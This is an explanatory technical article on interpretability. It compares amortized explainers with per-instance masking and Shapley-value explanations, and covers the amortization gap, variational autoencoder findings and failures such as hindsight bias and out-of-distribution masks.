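# Amortized and per-instance explanations of neural networks: how each method fails

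## Two ways to compute an explanation

An explanation of a neural network's prediction describes which parts of the input, or of the network itself, the prediction depended on. Networks do not output explanations with their predictions. For example, a classifier for film reviews outputs only the probability that a review is favorable. Anyone who wants to know why it gave a particular answer has to work that out afterward, usually by changing something and observing the output. The network under study is called the target model.

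Suppose the target model receives the sentence "The plot drags but the acting is wonderful" and returns a probability of 0.95 for "positive". A mask can explain this prediction. It is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per word, that sets how much of each word to keep. The mask (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1) keeps "acting" and "wonderful" and drops the other six words. If the target model still returns 0.93, those two words are enough to preserve the prediction. Erasure explains a prediction by searching for the smallest part of the input that preserves it. Ablation applies the same test inside the network, by removing or weakening a neuron or a layer and checking whether the output changes.

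The network needs some input at every position, so a dropped word has to be replaced with something. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) introduced DiffMask, a masking method for language models. It replaces each word's vector xᵢ with zᵢxᵢ + (1 − zᵢ)b, where zᵢ is the mask value and b is a "blank" vector learned during training. Multiplying by zero would have been simpler, but a vector of zeros may still carry information.

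### A loss to minimize

Many explanation methods share one form. Let f be the target model, x the example, e a candidate explanation and x̂ the masked input that e produces. The task is to find an e that makes this loss small:

L(e, x) = D(f(x), f(x̂)) + λ · size(e)

D measures the damage, which is how far masking the input moves the prediction. Size counts the words kept, and λ is the penalty for each one. Suppose that keeping "wonderful" alone does damage of 0.02, and keeping "acting" as well reduces the damage to 0.005. At λ = 0.01 the losses are 0.030 and 0.025, so the two-word explanation is chosen. At λ = 0.05 the losses for the same target model are 0.070 and 0.105, so the single word is chosen. De Cao and colleagues instead fix a tolerance for the damage and minimize the number of words kept subject to it.

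Methods that score each feature, instead of keeping or dropping it, solve a problem of the same form. The best known scores are Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing credit among players. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when the feature joins a subset of the others. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stochastic Amortization* that these values also solve a least-squares problem. The goal is to find scores whose sum over any subset of features is as close as possible to the target model's output on that subset. LIME, another popular method, solves a similar problem with different weights and an added penalty. In both problems, the misfit between the summed scores and the model's output replaces the damage, and the size term is optional.

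### Solving each time, or training once

The direct way to use the loss is to minimize it over e from scratch for each example, which gives a per-instance explanation. For short inputs the search can be exhaustive. A sentence of n words has 2ⁿ masks of zeros and ones, which is 256 for the review above and more than 33 million at 25 words. De Cao and colleagues stopped their exact search at 25 words, which covered 54% of their sentences. The usual substitute for exhaustive search is to relax the mask so that gradient descent can adjust it. When De Cao and colleagues optimized relaxed masks separately for each sentence, the result matched an exact optimum only about a third of the time, so a per-instance explanation may not minimize the loss.

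The other way is to train a second network, g, called an amortized explainer, that takes an example and outputs an explanation. Training adjusts g's weights to make L(g(x), x) low on average over many examples. Explaining a new example then takes one pass through g, with no search. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, calls such a model "fully amortized" because it doesn't use the objective after training. Each explanation can't be chosen separately, since the same weights have to serve every example and a change that improves one explanation may make another worse.

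Semi-amortized methods combine the two approaches by starting from g(x) and refining it on the single example. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) built such an explainer, AHA, which ranks the pixels of an image by importance. They score a ranking partly by "insertion", the average probability of the predicted class as pixels return to a blank image, most important first. A single pass through the explainer reached 0.611, and three gradient steps on its weights for each image raised that to 0.649. The one-pass output therefore had room for improvement, and its full shortfall against the best explanation for that example under the same objective is the amortization gap. Amos would call AHA's approach warm-starting and keeps "semi-amortized" for methods whose training already accounts for the later refinement, but the broad sense of the term covers both.

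An amortized explanation is still local. A global explanation describes the model as a whole and is the same for every input ("this classifier relies on adjectives and ignores punctuation"). An amortized explainer uses one set of weights but gives a different mask for each sentence, so Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient XAI Techniques*, class its output with local explanations. Its explanations can become close to global, though. In *GRAIL* (2026), which explains models of time series, the fast explainer converged to the mean of its training targets unless it had an extra input channel giving each point's position.

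### Learning from the objective or from a teacher

There are two ways to train g, and they fail differently. AHA and DiffMask train it directly on the objective. The explainer produces an explanation, the target model runs on the altered input, and the resulting loss is used to update the explainer. The other way, imitation, is to run a slow method on a set of examples and train g to reproduce its outputs, typically by minimizing squared error. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a text explainer trained this way, a BERT language model that learns from precomputed Shapley scores and can explain a new sentence without altered copies of it.

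Imitation is convenient when the objective is slow to evaluate, but Amos notes that it works poorly when an example has several equally good solutions. For example, a review might call a film both "superb" and "wonderful", where either word alone preserves the prediction. If the teacher picks one of the two at random, squared error pushes the imitator to give each word a half, which the teacher never does. Squared error also penalizes deviations regardless of whether they affect the objective. Learning from the objective avoids both problems, but it needs gradients and sometimes gets stuck in a poor local optimum.

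An imitator also learns its teacher's systematic errors, though not necessarily its random ones. Covert and colleagues showed for squared error that noise in the teacher's scores slows learning but doesn't change the function g converges to, provided the scores are correct on average. If they are wrong on average, g converges to the wrong function, however many examples it is trained on.

### Faithfulness

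The goal is faithfulness rather than a low loss. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the target model computes. For real models, nobody has correct explanations to compare against, and human judgment cannot supply them. People can mark the words that would lead them to call a review positive, but De Cao and colleagues argue that agreement with those marks shows only that an explanation is plausible. Someone looking for defects cares most about the cases where the model does not behave like a person. De Cao and colleagues therefore first checked their method on a network that compares how often two digits occur in a sequence, which was small and simple enough that they could work out from its internal states which inputs should get credit.

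For larger models researchers fall back on removal tests. Two common ones for text, with formulas in *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025), are

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)
comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

where r is the set of words the explanation picks out and p is the probability of the class in question. A good explanation should have low sufficiency (the chosen words alone nearly restore the prediction) and high comprehensiveness (removing them ruins it). In the running example sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02. Comprehensiveness requires running the classifier on "The plot drags but the is", and there the trouble starts. That string is an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the training data. If the probability collapses, the reason may be that the evidence is gone, or that the classifier behaves erratically on broken sentences. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026),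 in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, get around this by training a language model on masked text from the start, so that a missing word is a normal input. That is no help with a model somebody else has already trained.

The choice of blank also matters. A survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, lists zeros, the average input, a random training example and a blurred image among the options, and concludes that no method of scoring features is free of such assumptions. It cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, which found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Evaluating AHA with the insertion test and its reverse, deletion, is somewhat circular. AHA trains on smoothed versions of both tests, so a good score partly shows that training worked. Schinagl and colleagues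 call these tests proxy measures and also report others.

### Counting passes

The computation needed for an explanation is easiest to compare in passes, where one pass is one run of the target model on one input. Exact Shapley values need a pass for every subset of features. For the 13 features of a standard census dataset, that is 8,192 passes per prediction. For an image cut into 196 patches, the number of passes has 60 digits, so people use a sample of the subsets instead. The usual sampling program, KernelSHAP, defaults to 2,440 passes for such an image, and Covert and colleagues used a million to get reference values they could treat as exact. An amortized explainer explains a new example without running the target model on altered inputs. It needs at most one pass, on the unaltered input, and only if it uses the target model's internal states, as DiffMask does.

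AHA explains an image in 0.016 seconds with one pass, or 0.547 seconds with three refinement steps, while a rival that optimizes each image separately takes 13.6 seconds. But training AHA took about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors, and a new target model needs a new explainer. Schinagl and colleagues put the break-even point against that rival at roughly 1,200 images. They count elapsed time, and adding up the time on all four processors would raise the figure to nearly 5,000. Against a faster per-image method, which takes about a second, the break-even point is 14,000 images even in elapsed time. Amortization is therefore not worthwhile for someone who wants to understand only a dozen puzzling predictions.

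Whether the faster amortized methods are less accurate depends on how the comparison is set up. Chuang and colleagues report that, on the census data, a sampling method took 0.99 seconds per explanation and an amortized one took 0.00015, but the amortized method's error was more than three times as large (0.007 against 0.0021). Covert and colleagues instead gave both methods the same total amount of computation, including training. The amortized explainer came closer to the reference values on every dataset size they tried, from 250 to 10,000 images, because pooling many rough estimates averaged out their noise. Both experiments measure closeness to Shapley values, which is different from faithfulness.

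### Where the word comes from

To amortize a cost is to spread it out, as with a loan. The term came into machine learning through statistical inference, which means working back from data to hidden causes. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, described "amortized inference" as doing computation upfront so that later questions can be answered quickly. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, contrasted it with "memoryless" algorithms, which treat every question as new. In their experiment, people who had already answered a simple question about a network of possible defectors tended to carry that answer, accurate or not, into a harder question that contained it. The answers were not correlated when the harder question came first.

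The idea spread with the variational autoencoder, a model that describes each data point by a short probabilistic code. In Amos's example, optimizing the codes from scratch for a batch of 1,024 images takes 8 seconds, while a trained encoder predicts codes of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds. Sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's internal activations as combinations of a few learned directions, use an encoder for the same reason.

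### Does sharing help or hide?

The difference in speed is uncontroversial, but there are two competing views on how sharing one explainer across examples affects the explanations.

One argument is that sharing regularizes, meaning that it keeps a method from fitting accidents. A search on a single example can exploit any quirk that lowers the loss there, while a shared network can learn only patterns that help across many examples. De Cao and colleagues make a version of this argument. They present amortization as part of their remedy for hindsight bias, the error of calling a word unused because it can be removed once the prediction is known. When they switched amortization off, the masks again looked like those of erasure. However, their explainer also has access to different information than a per-instance search does, so sharing may not explain the whole improvement. Shu, Bui and colleagues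 had made a related argument for variational autoencoders in *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018), where deliberately smoothing the encoder improved results on new data. A review, *Amortized Variational Inference* (2022), notes that too little encoder capacity widens the amortization gap, while too much makes the encoder generalize badly.

The opposing view is that an explainer shared across inputs hides what is specific to each one. Chuang and colleagues warn that amortized explainers may lose quality because they learn the general distribution of explanations instead of attending to the single case. Schinagl and colleagues retrained an image classifier with a small white circle added to every picture of sunglasses, so that the circle became a shortcut to the answer. AHA's single pass highlighted the usual features of the class, and the circle appeared only after refinement on the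 individual image. This was a hard test because the explainer had learned from the classifier as it was before the retraining.

The regularizing thesis can hold only if the loss is an imperfect measure of faithfulness and the shared explainer misses the minimum in a way that makes its explanations more faithful. If the loss measured faithfulness perfectly, a thorough search on each example would always do at least as well as a shared explainer, and sharing could help only by saving time or making up for poor searches.

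In *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors*, Nekka, Seba and colleagues (2026) compared an amortized explainer with a per-instance search on the same detector, which looks for fraud-like activity in networks of messages. The amortized explainer took 0.66 milliseconds, against 178 for the search, and its rankings changed less when the input changed slightly (a stability of 0.913, against 0.538). The per-instance search did better on a combined removal test, 0.383 to 0.286, although the amortized score varied by 0.078 across three training runs. The researchers count stability as a strength, and it is useful to an analyst working through a list of alarms, but an explainer that gave the same ranking for every input would be perfectly stable and would explain nothing about any particular alarm.

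## The amortization gap and when it matters

The amortization gap on an example x is the loss of the explainer's output minus the lowest loss that any explanation of x could reach:

gap(x) = L(g(x), x) − minₑ L(e, x)

The gap is never negative, because the explainer's output g(x) is one of the candidates e, so the minimum over all candidates can't be higher than L(g(x), x). A gap of zero means no search would find an explanation with a lower loss.

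This holds only if both terms use the same loss and the same set of candidates, and if the second term is the real minimum. Practical searches often stop before reaching it. *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders* (Kim, Wiseman and colleagues, 2018) compared ways of inferring the hidden causes behind short sequences generated by a fixed model. A trained network reached a loss of 21.77, while a per-instance search of 20 steps from a random start reached 22.33. The measured gap was negative only because the search had not finished.

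A perfect per-instance solver never has a higher loss than a shared explainer, so sharing can improve explanations only where the loss is an imperfect proxy for the truth. A small calculation shows how this can happen and what the downside is.

### Eleven examples

Suppose an explanation is a single number e, the importance of one feature, and the true importance is 1 in each of ten examples. The loss is (e − m)², where m is the optimum that a per-instance search finds. Ideally m would be 1 for every example, but here it is 1.5 for five of them and 0.5 for the other five, perhaps because the target model behaves oddly on masked inputs. The search outputs m, so its loss is zero, but its squared error against the truth is 0.25 on every example.

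The crudest amortized explainer outputs the same number for every example. The average loss is lowest when that number is the mean of the optima, which is 1. The explainer's amortization gap is then its mean squared distance from the optima, 0.25, but its true error is zero.

If we add an eleventh example in which the target model ignores the feature, so that the truth and the optimum are both 0, the mean of the optima drops to 10/11, or about 0.91.

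| | Per-instance search | Constant explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Average amortization gap | 0 | 0.310 |
| Mean squared error against the truth | 0.227 | 0.083 |
| Squared error on the eleventh example | 0 | 0.83 |

The constant explainer still has the lower average error, by a factor of almost three. But it marks the feature as important in the one example where it isn't, and someone auditing the model may be looking for that example.

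A constant explainer averages the per-example optima, each of which is the true value plus an error. Averaging removes errors that cancel across examples, but it also removes real differences between the examples. The constant therefore has a lower mean squared error than the optima exactly when the variance of the errors is larger than the variance of the true values. Here the variances are 0.227 and 0.083. The constant would still have the lower error with three examples like the eleventh, but it would have the higher error with four. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all point the same way. If all ten original optima had been 1.5, a constant explainer trained on them would also have output 1.5.

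### Three restrictions

The word "amortization" bundles three restrictions that a per-instance search doesn't have, and each can be changed without the others.

One is limited capacity, meaning that g can express only some functions of its input. The constant explainer is an extreme case. If g is instead large enough to memorize all eleven examples, training it on the same loss makes it output 1.5, 0.5 or 0 as required, which closes the gap but reproduces every error of the search. So amortization doesn't by itself protect against a bad loss. The best explainer here lies between these extremes. It can tell the eleventh example from the rest but can't tell the 1.5s from the 0.5s, so it outputs 0 for the eleventh and 1 for the others, which is right every time. Whether a real explainer behaves like this depends on whether the errors the loss introduces are harder to predict from the input than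 the real differences between examples, and amortization doesn't guarantee that they are.

Training also restricts g by fitting it to an average over a dataset, so common kinds of example count for more than rare ones. If the eleventh example had appeared ten times in the data, the constant would have been 0.5. A network with unlimited capacity can minimize every term separately, so the average forces no compromise on the training examples, though the choice of data still affects what the network does with new inputs. Wang, Dalca and Sabuncu (2021), in *Regularization-Agnostic Compressed Sensing MRI Reconstruction with Hypernetworks*, encountered this interaction between capacity and the weighting of the data. They trained one network to produce the weights of a second, which reconstructs brain scans, for any setting of two penalty terms. Sampling the settings uniformly used capacity on settings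 that could never give a usable scan. Updating the network only on the quarter of each batch that best fitted the measurements improved reconstructions, but by less for the largest network.

The last is limited information. If two examples give g the same input but have different optima, g must be wrong on at least one of them, whatever its size and training data. A per-instance search queries the loss directly, so it measures how the target model responds to altered versions of the input. After training, a fully amortized explainer gets information about an example only from its own input. Researchers can add information to that input, such as the target model's internal states, or withhold the same information from a per-instance method.

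Wang and colleagues write that amortization "has been shown to act as a natural regularizer", reasoning that one network has to work for any possible measurement. This argument is about capacity and averaging, and their experiments don't test it because they compare trained networks with one another. An experiment that replaces a per-instance search with a small network that also sees different inputs changes all three restrictions at once, so it can't show which one made the difference.

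### Lessons from variational autoencoders

Most of what researchers know about the gap comes from variational autoencoders. Such a model has a decoder, which generates a data point x from a hidden code z, and an encoder, which works back from x to the codes that probably produced it. The exact answer to the encoder's problem is the posterior p(z|x), which is usually too expensive to compute. The encoder outputs a simpler distribution q instead, typically a Gaussian that treats the coordinates of z as independent. Training maximizes a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the data, and the two differ by a known quantity:

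log p(x) = bound(q, x) + KL(q ‖ p(z|x))

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the posterior and is never negative.

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split this shortfall into two gaps. The approximation gap is the loss that remains even when a separate search finds the best Gaussian for each data point. The amortization gap is the additional loss from using the encoder's Gaussian instead. They measured both on training images, in nats (units of log-likelihood with natural logarithms).

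| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| CIFAR-10, reduced to 3 bits per pixel | 14.75 | 37.47 |

On the hardest images, the encoder accounted for most of the shortfall. The split between the amortization and approximation gaps depends partly on the decoder, which trains alongside the encoder and learns to have posteriors that a Gaussian fits well. In another experiment, Cremer and colleagues therefore froze a trained decoder and fitted new encoders to it. An encoder with no hidden layers had an amortization gap of 43.2 nats and an approximation gap of 1.9 nats, so limited encoder capacity alone can produce a large amortization gap.

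A larger encoder can reduce the amortization gap on its training images. Raising the number of units per layer from 200 to 500 cut the gap on the clothing images from 4.22 to 3.09 nats, but on held-out images a larger encoder overfitted and its bound got worse. Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022) isolated this effect in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*. They trained a variational autoencoder on digits for 1,000 epochs, long enough for its performance on test images to deteriorate, then kept the decoder and retrained the encoder on the test images themselves. Most of the deterioration disappeared, so most of the overfitting had been in the shared encoder. This casts doubt on the view that sharing an encoder regularizes. A separate search for each test image has no training set to overfit, although it can still exploit flaws in the loss. To reduce the encoder's overfitting, they trained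 it on an even mixture of real images and images sampled from the decoder.

Shu and colleagues drew a different lesson from the same weakness and restricted the encoder on purpose. One of their methods adds random noise to the encoder's input during training. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the best encoder then outputs a weighted average of the solutions for all the training examples, with the most weight on the nearest ones. More noise spreads the weight more evenly, and in the limit every example has equal weight, which gives the constant explainer of the eleven-example calculation. A moderate amount of noise improved the model, lowering the negative log-likelihood of test digits from 86.93 to 86.46 nats and that of Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, from 110.32 to 109.31. A larger encoder without noise raised the figure for digits to 87.43,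 and too much noise made the model underfit.

These improvements are in how well the *decoder* models new data. A smooth encoder regularizes training by penalizing decoders whose posteriors it can't predict, which pushes the decoder toward simpler posteriors. If the decoder were fixed, log p(x) would be fixed too, and restricting the encoder couldn't improve it.

Kim and colleagues instead tried to remove the gap during training. Their semi-amortized method differentiates through the gradient steps that refine the encoder's output, so the encoder learns to propose good starting points for refinement. On the fixed sequence generator, 20 refinement steps reduced the loss to 20.13, close to the estimated optimum of 19.63 and well below what either the encoder or the search had reached alone.

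Kim and colleagues also trained decoders from scratch on questions and answers from Yahoo. The ordinary variational autoencoder suffered from posterior collapse, in which the encoder gives nearly the same distribution for every text and the decoder learns to ignore the code. The average divergence of its codes from the default distribution was 0.01 nats, against 7.19 for the semi-amortized model. Per-instance search didn't prevent the collapse either, reaching only 0.41 nats after 20 steps. The semi-amortized model also predicted the text better, with a perplexity of 60.4 against 62.5 for the ordinary model (lower is better). To find out whether better inference at test time explained this, they discarded the encoders and ran a fresh search on each trained decoder. With 40 steps, the ordinary model improved only from 62.7 to 62.3, so most of the benefit had come from training a different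 decoder.

### When the gap can close

A larger network can't always close the gap, even on its own training data. In *Amortized Variational Inference: When and Why?*, Margossian and Blei (2023) worked out when it can. They prove that the solutions available to a shared encoder are always a strict subset of those available to separate optimization. For example, an encoder must give identical data points the same solution, while separate optimization may give them different ones. The encoder can still close the gap if its subset includes the best solutions. For this, each input must contain enough information for some function to map it to its optimum, and the network must have enough capacity to express that function.

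The function exists whenever each data point has its own hidden variable and the points are linked only through shared parameters. In the simplest example of Margossian and Blei, three learned numbers gave the best Gaussian for each of 10,000 observations, while separate optimization has to fit 20,000 numbers. Their "saw" time series is different because each hidden variable also depends on the previous observation. An encoder given only the current observation did not match separate optimization even with 20 units per layer, but four units were enough when it was also given the previous observation. In a hidden Markov model, where each hidden state depends on the one before it, every observation can affect every state differently, and in general no encoder given only part of the series can match separate optimization.

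They also suggest an informal test, which is to run a few steps of per-instance optimization from the trained shared network's output and see whether the loss improves. If it does, the network may be too small, or training may have stopped in a poor local optimum. A lack of improvement is less informative, because a difficult loss can take many steps to improve. AHA's refinement amounts to this test.

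How much refinement a shared predictor needs is the subject of Pan, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *Memory–Computation Tradeoffs in Semi Amortized Parametric Optimization*. In place of a neural network they use a store of solved problems. A new problem starts from the solution of its nearest stored neighbor and takes K gradient steps. For smooth, bowl-shaped losses, the number of stored solutions needed to guarantee an error of at most ε on every problem grows no faster than

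(ρᴷ / ε)ᵈ

where d is the number of parameters that distinguish one problem from another, and ρ, which is less than 1, reflects how fast the gradient steps converge. With ρ = 1/2 and d = 10, each additional step cuts the store by a factor of about 1,000. The requirement also rises with how sharply the solution changes as the problem changes. Masking losses for neural networks are rarely bowl-shaped, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly, but the dependence on sharpness is likely to. A shared explainer should have most trouble near the point where a small change to the input makes the target model switch from one cue to another. And since Pan and colleagues require accuracy on every problem, their guarantee covers the eleventh example, which training on an average loss does not.

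### What carries over to explanations

The definition of the gap, the proof that it can't be negative, and the refinement test apply unchanged to explanations. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) applied the concept to sparse autoencoders in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* and found that the encoder was not the main source of error. Amortized explainers probably overfit as encoders do, since they also learn from a finite set of examples. Their overfitting may be easier to fix, because training an explainer on the objective requires only inputs and the target model, not human labels.

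When the target model is fixed, an explainer that sees the whole input has enough information in principle to produce the best explanation for each example. The loss on one example doesn't depend on any other, so some function maps every input to a best explanation (picking one where several are equally good). The explainer lacks information only if its designer withholds part of the input, or if the target model changes after the explainer is trained, as in a test where Schinagl and colleagues retrained the classifier to rely on a white circle.

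The decoder gains that Shu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues found do not carry over to explainers, because they depend on training the decoder and the encoder together, while an explainer has to describe a model that already exists. *RAW-Explainer* (2025), a method for models that predict missing links in knowledge graphs, keeps the target model frozen because a model trained along with its explainer could learn to rely on links that the mask marks as unimportant. The explanation would then describe a new model. Results from variational autoencoders are therefore weak support for the claim that sharing makes explanations more faithful.

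The largest difference is in the objective. With a fixed decoder, log p(x) is constant, so raising the bound by one nat reduces the KL divergence from q to the posterior by exactly one nat. The posterior is the correct answer under the model, and the per-instance optimum is the closest approximation to it within the chosen family of distributions, so closing the amortization gap always improves the result.

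No such identity connects a masking loss to faithfulness. In the film review example, a larger size penalty changed the best explanation although the target model stayed the same. Sarpong and Commey describe a well-known masking method for images that penalizes both the mask's size and its roughness. Its successor fixes the mask's area instead of penalizing it, which removes the sensitivity to the size penalty, but someone still has to choose the area. The damage term has the problem of out-of-distribution inputs, and optimization makes it worse. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) points out that optimizing an input without constraints soon produces such inputs.

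Refinement on a masking loss can therefore make an explanation worse. In the eleven-example calculation, suppose refinement starts from the constant 10/11 and each step covers half the remaining distance to the example's own optimum. One step reduces the squared error on the eleventh example from 0.83 to 0.21 and the mean error slightly, from 0.083 to 0.077. A second step reduces the error on the eleventh example to 0.05 but raises the mean to 0.133, because the other ten are moving toward their faulty optima. The amortization gap shrinks by a factor of four at each step, so it does not reveal this increase. Refinement also offsets some of the time that amortization saves. Based on figures from Schinagl and colleagues, three refinement steps nearly double AHA's break-even point against the faster per-image method, to about 26,000 images.

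Refining only the examples that need it would be better. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) propose a method for this in *Selective Explanations*. It tries to detect an amortized explainer's low-quality outputs and improves those, using the amortized explanation as an initial guess. The user sets the fraction of examples to improve. In the toy calculation, the eleventh example has the largest gap, and fully refining only that example would bring the mean squared error below 0.01. This works because the loss happens to be correct on that example. If the example with the largest gap had a badly wrong optimum, refining it would have replaced a roughly correct explanation with a wrong one.

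## How explanations optimized for one example go wrong

A per-instance search that finds the true minimum of its loss has no amortization gap, but its explanation can still mislead in three ways. In hindsight bias, the target model responds sensibly to the masked input, but the reader wrongly infers that the removed parts played no role in the original prediction. A mask can also exploit the target model's odd behavior on out-of-distribution inputs, so that the prediction stays the same only because the model processes the remaining input incorrectly. Finally, when several equally good masks identify different evidence, the search returns one more or less arbitrarily, and a reader may mistake it for a complete explanation.

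### Six votes

Suppose a target model takes six votes, four yes and two no, and answers "yes" when the yes-votes outnumber the no-votes. A blanked vote counts for neither side. Erasure looks for the smallest set of votes that preserves the answer when the rest are blanked. Any one of the four yes-votes is enough, since one is more than zero. Each of these four possible explanations has a precision of 100%, because the model did count the vote it contains, and a recall of 1/6, because the model also counted the other five.

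This ballot shows both hindsight bias and non-unique optima, but they can occur separately. If the ballot had two yes-votes and four no-votes, the model would output "no", as it would for an empty ballot, so the smallest sufficient set would be empty. That optimum is unique, but it omits all six votes the model counted.

The out-of-distribution failure can occur if training never included blanks and the model happens to count each one as half a yes-vote. It still gets every full ballot right, but six blanks now amount to three yes-votes against none, so the empty set is "sufficient" for "yes" as well. This explanation reflects how the model treats blanks, which has no bearing on how it classified the real ballot.

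Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, tested erasure on a trained network. Each input was a hub with 6 to 12 colored edges, and the network had to say whether one named color occurred more often than another. It classified every example correctly, which required counting both colors, so the researchers knew that the edges of those two colors deserved credit. Erasure selected only edges that deserved credit (100% precision) but found just 16.7% of them (recall).

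### What the smallest sufficient subset explains

Whether one yes-vote is a wrong explanation depends on the question. Several reasonable questions about the same ballot have different answers:

| Question | Smallest answer | Number of such answers | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which votes give "yes" if the rest are blank? | One yes-vote | 4 | 1/6 |
| Which votes change the answer if blanked? | Two yes-votes | 6 | 1/3 |
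| Which votes guarantee "yes" however the rest are cast? | Four yes-votes | 1 | 2/3 |
| Which votes did the model count? | All six | 1 | 1 |

De Cao and colleagues regard the one-vote answer as wrong. They argue that even if an input can be dropped, the model may not "know" that it can. The model could not have determined that five of the votes were dispensable before counting them. Someone who took the one-vote answer to mean that the other five votes didn't matter would also wrongly predict that the output would stay "yes" if all five became no-votes.

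The opposing view is that the subset correctly answers the question in the first row. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) defines an explanation as a smallest part of an image that is sufficient for the same top label. This definition comes from the theory of actual causality, which deals with what caused a particular outcome. On this view, all four answers are true, and the remedy is to report several of them. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) distinguishes sufficient from necessary explanations and calls an explanation complete if it is both. On the ballot, any two yes-votes are complete in this sense, although they leave out four votes that the model counted.

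Both views are compatible if the explanation is labeled correctly. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, borrow the term "socially misaligned" for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect. One of their examples is a set of features selected after the decision and presented as what the decision relied on. Erasure identifies evidence that would have been enough for the decision. That can be useful for learning how little evidence triggers a decision, but it is dangerous in an audit for a forbidden attribute, because the search will omit the attribute whenever the other evidence suffices, even if the model used it.

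### Questions reduced to one word

On real models, the failures are harder to tell apart. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important words from an input as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. They used three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), judging how a second sentence relates to a first (SNLI), and answering questions about an image (VQA). They shortened only the question or the second sentence, which fell to an average of 2.3 words for SQuAD, 1.5 for SNLI and 2.3 for VQA. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

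Crowd workers then saw 200 examples per task, all of which the model had classified correctly. On SQuAD the workers' score fell from 80.6 with the full question to 31.7 with the reduced one, and on VQA from 76.1 to 40.6. When asked to choose between the reduced version and one with random words deleted, workers picked each about equally often on most tasks.

Feng and colleagues attribute the results to overconfidence, since the models were never trained to be unsure about broken questions. De Cao and colleagues cite the same results as an example of hindsight bias. We can't tell from the human scores which diagnosis is right, because they show only that the fragments don't give a person enough information.

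Some of the absurd explanations may also be accurate. When Feng and colleagues fed reduced SNLI sentences to a model with a different architecture, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. This agreement could come from a regularity in the shared training data, and is unlikely to come from an accident of one network's weights. In another case, the paragraph said where both the Panthers and the Broncos had practiced, and the question asked about the Broncos. The procedure deleted "Broncos" first, and the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9. The remaining question was still nearly normal English, but no reader could have answered it. Feng and colleagues call this a failure of the model, not of the explanation method.

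### Masks that paint instead of delete

Gradient descent over the pixels of an image has much more freedom than the deletion of whole words. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, searched for the smallest deletion that would make an image classifier lose its prediction, where deleting meant substituting a constant color, noise or a blur. Without safeguards, the search found artifacts that defeated the classifier. One mask added structured swirls along the rim of a cup, and another left a pole intact but added sharp patterns to the sky beside it. These two examples don't show how often this happens, but the researchers describe the objective as "strongly attracted" to artifacts. Artifacts are more likely with a constant color or noise than with a blur, because those substitutions create sharp contrasts.

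A surprising mask may still be right. For a picture labeled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. When Fong and Vedaldi edited the picture by hand, removing the spoon lowered the "chocolate sauce" score more than removing the jar, and the training images for that class seemed to contain more spoons than jars. Since a crude edit reproduced the effect, the effect did not depend on the fine structure of the mask.

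*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) showed that crude edits also distort a model's predictions. When the researchers blacked out square patches of photographs, the predictions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, shifted toward classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which resemble the pattern of black squares more than the photograph. Once a quarter of the image was blacked out, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original object.

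They also optimized a mask for each image with Fong and Vedaldi's method, using a 14 × 14 grid and replacing masked patches with black. Removing the patches that these masks ranked highest changed the predictions no faster than removing random patches. But blacking out almost anything changes ResNet-50's predictions, so the test could not have distinguished good masks from bad ones.

### Whether the blank was in the training data

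Hase and colleagues explain why out-of-distribution inputs are a problem even for someone who only wants to understand one fixed model. They argue that for a given model, the replacement is clearly what changed the output, so the usual complaint that nobody can tell whether removal or unfamiliarity changed it doesn't apply. Their concern is the source of the model's response to the replacement. Suppose a language model learns to classify single words by sentiment, and an explanation compares each word with a special mask symbol that never appeared in that training. The model's output for the symbol can't reflect anything it learned from the data. It depends on factors such as the random seed and the training settings, and so does every explanation that uses it.

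To measure the effect, they trained some classifiers normally and others on a mixture of full and masked texts, then ran several search methods with about 1,000 passes per explanation. On SNLI, even random search found subsets of words with an average sufficiency of −1.5 points for the normal models, meaning that on average the subsets made the models more confident than the full text did. For the models trained on masked text, the same search did worse, averaging 15.4 points. Near-perfect explanations were easy to find for the normal models, probably because unfamiliar inputs can push their confidence to extremes.

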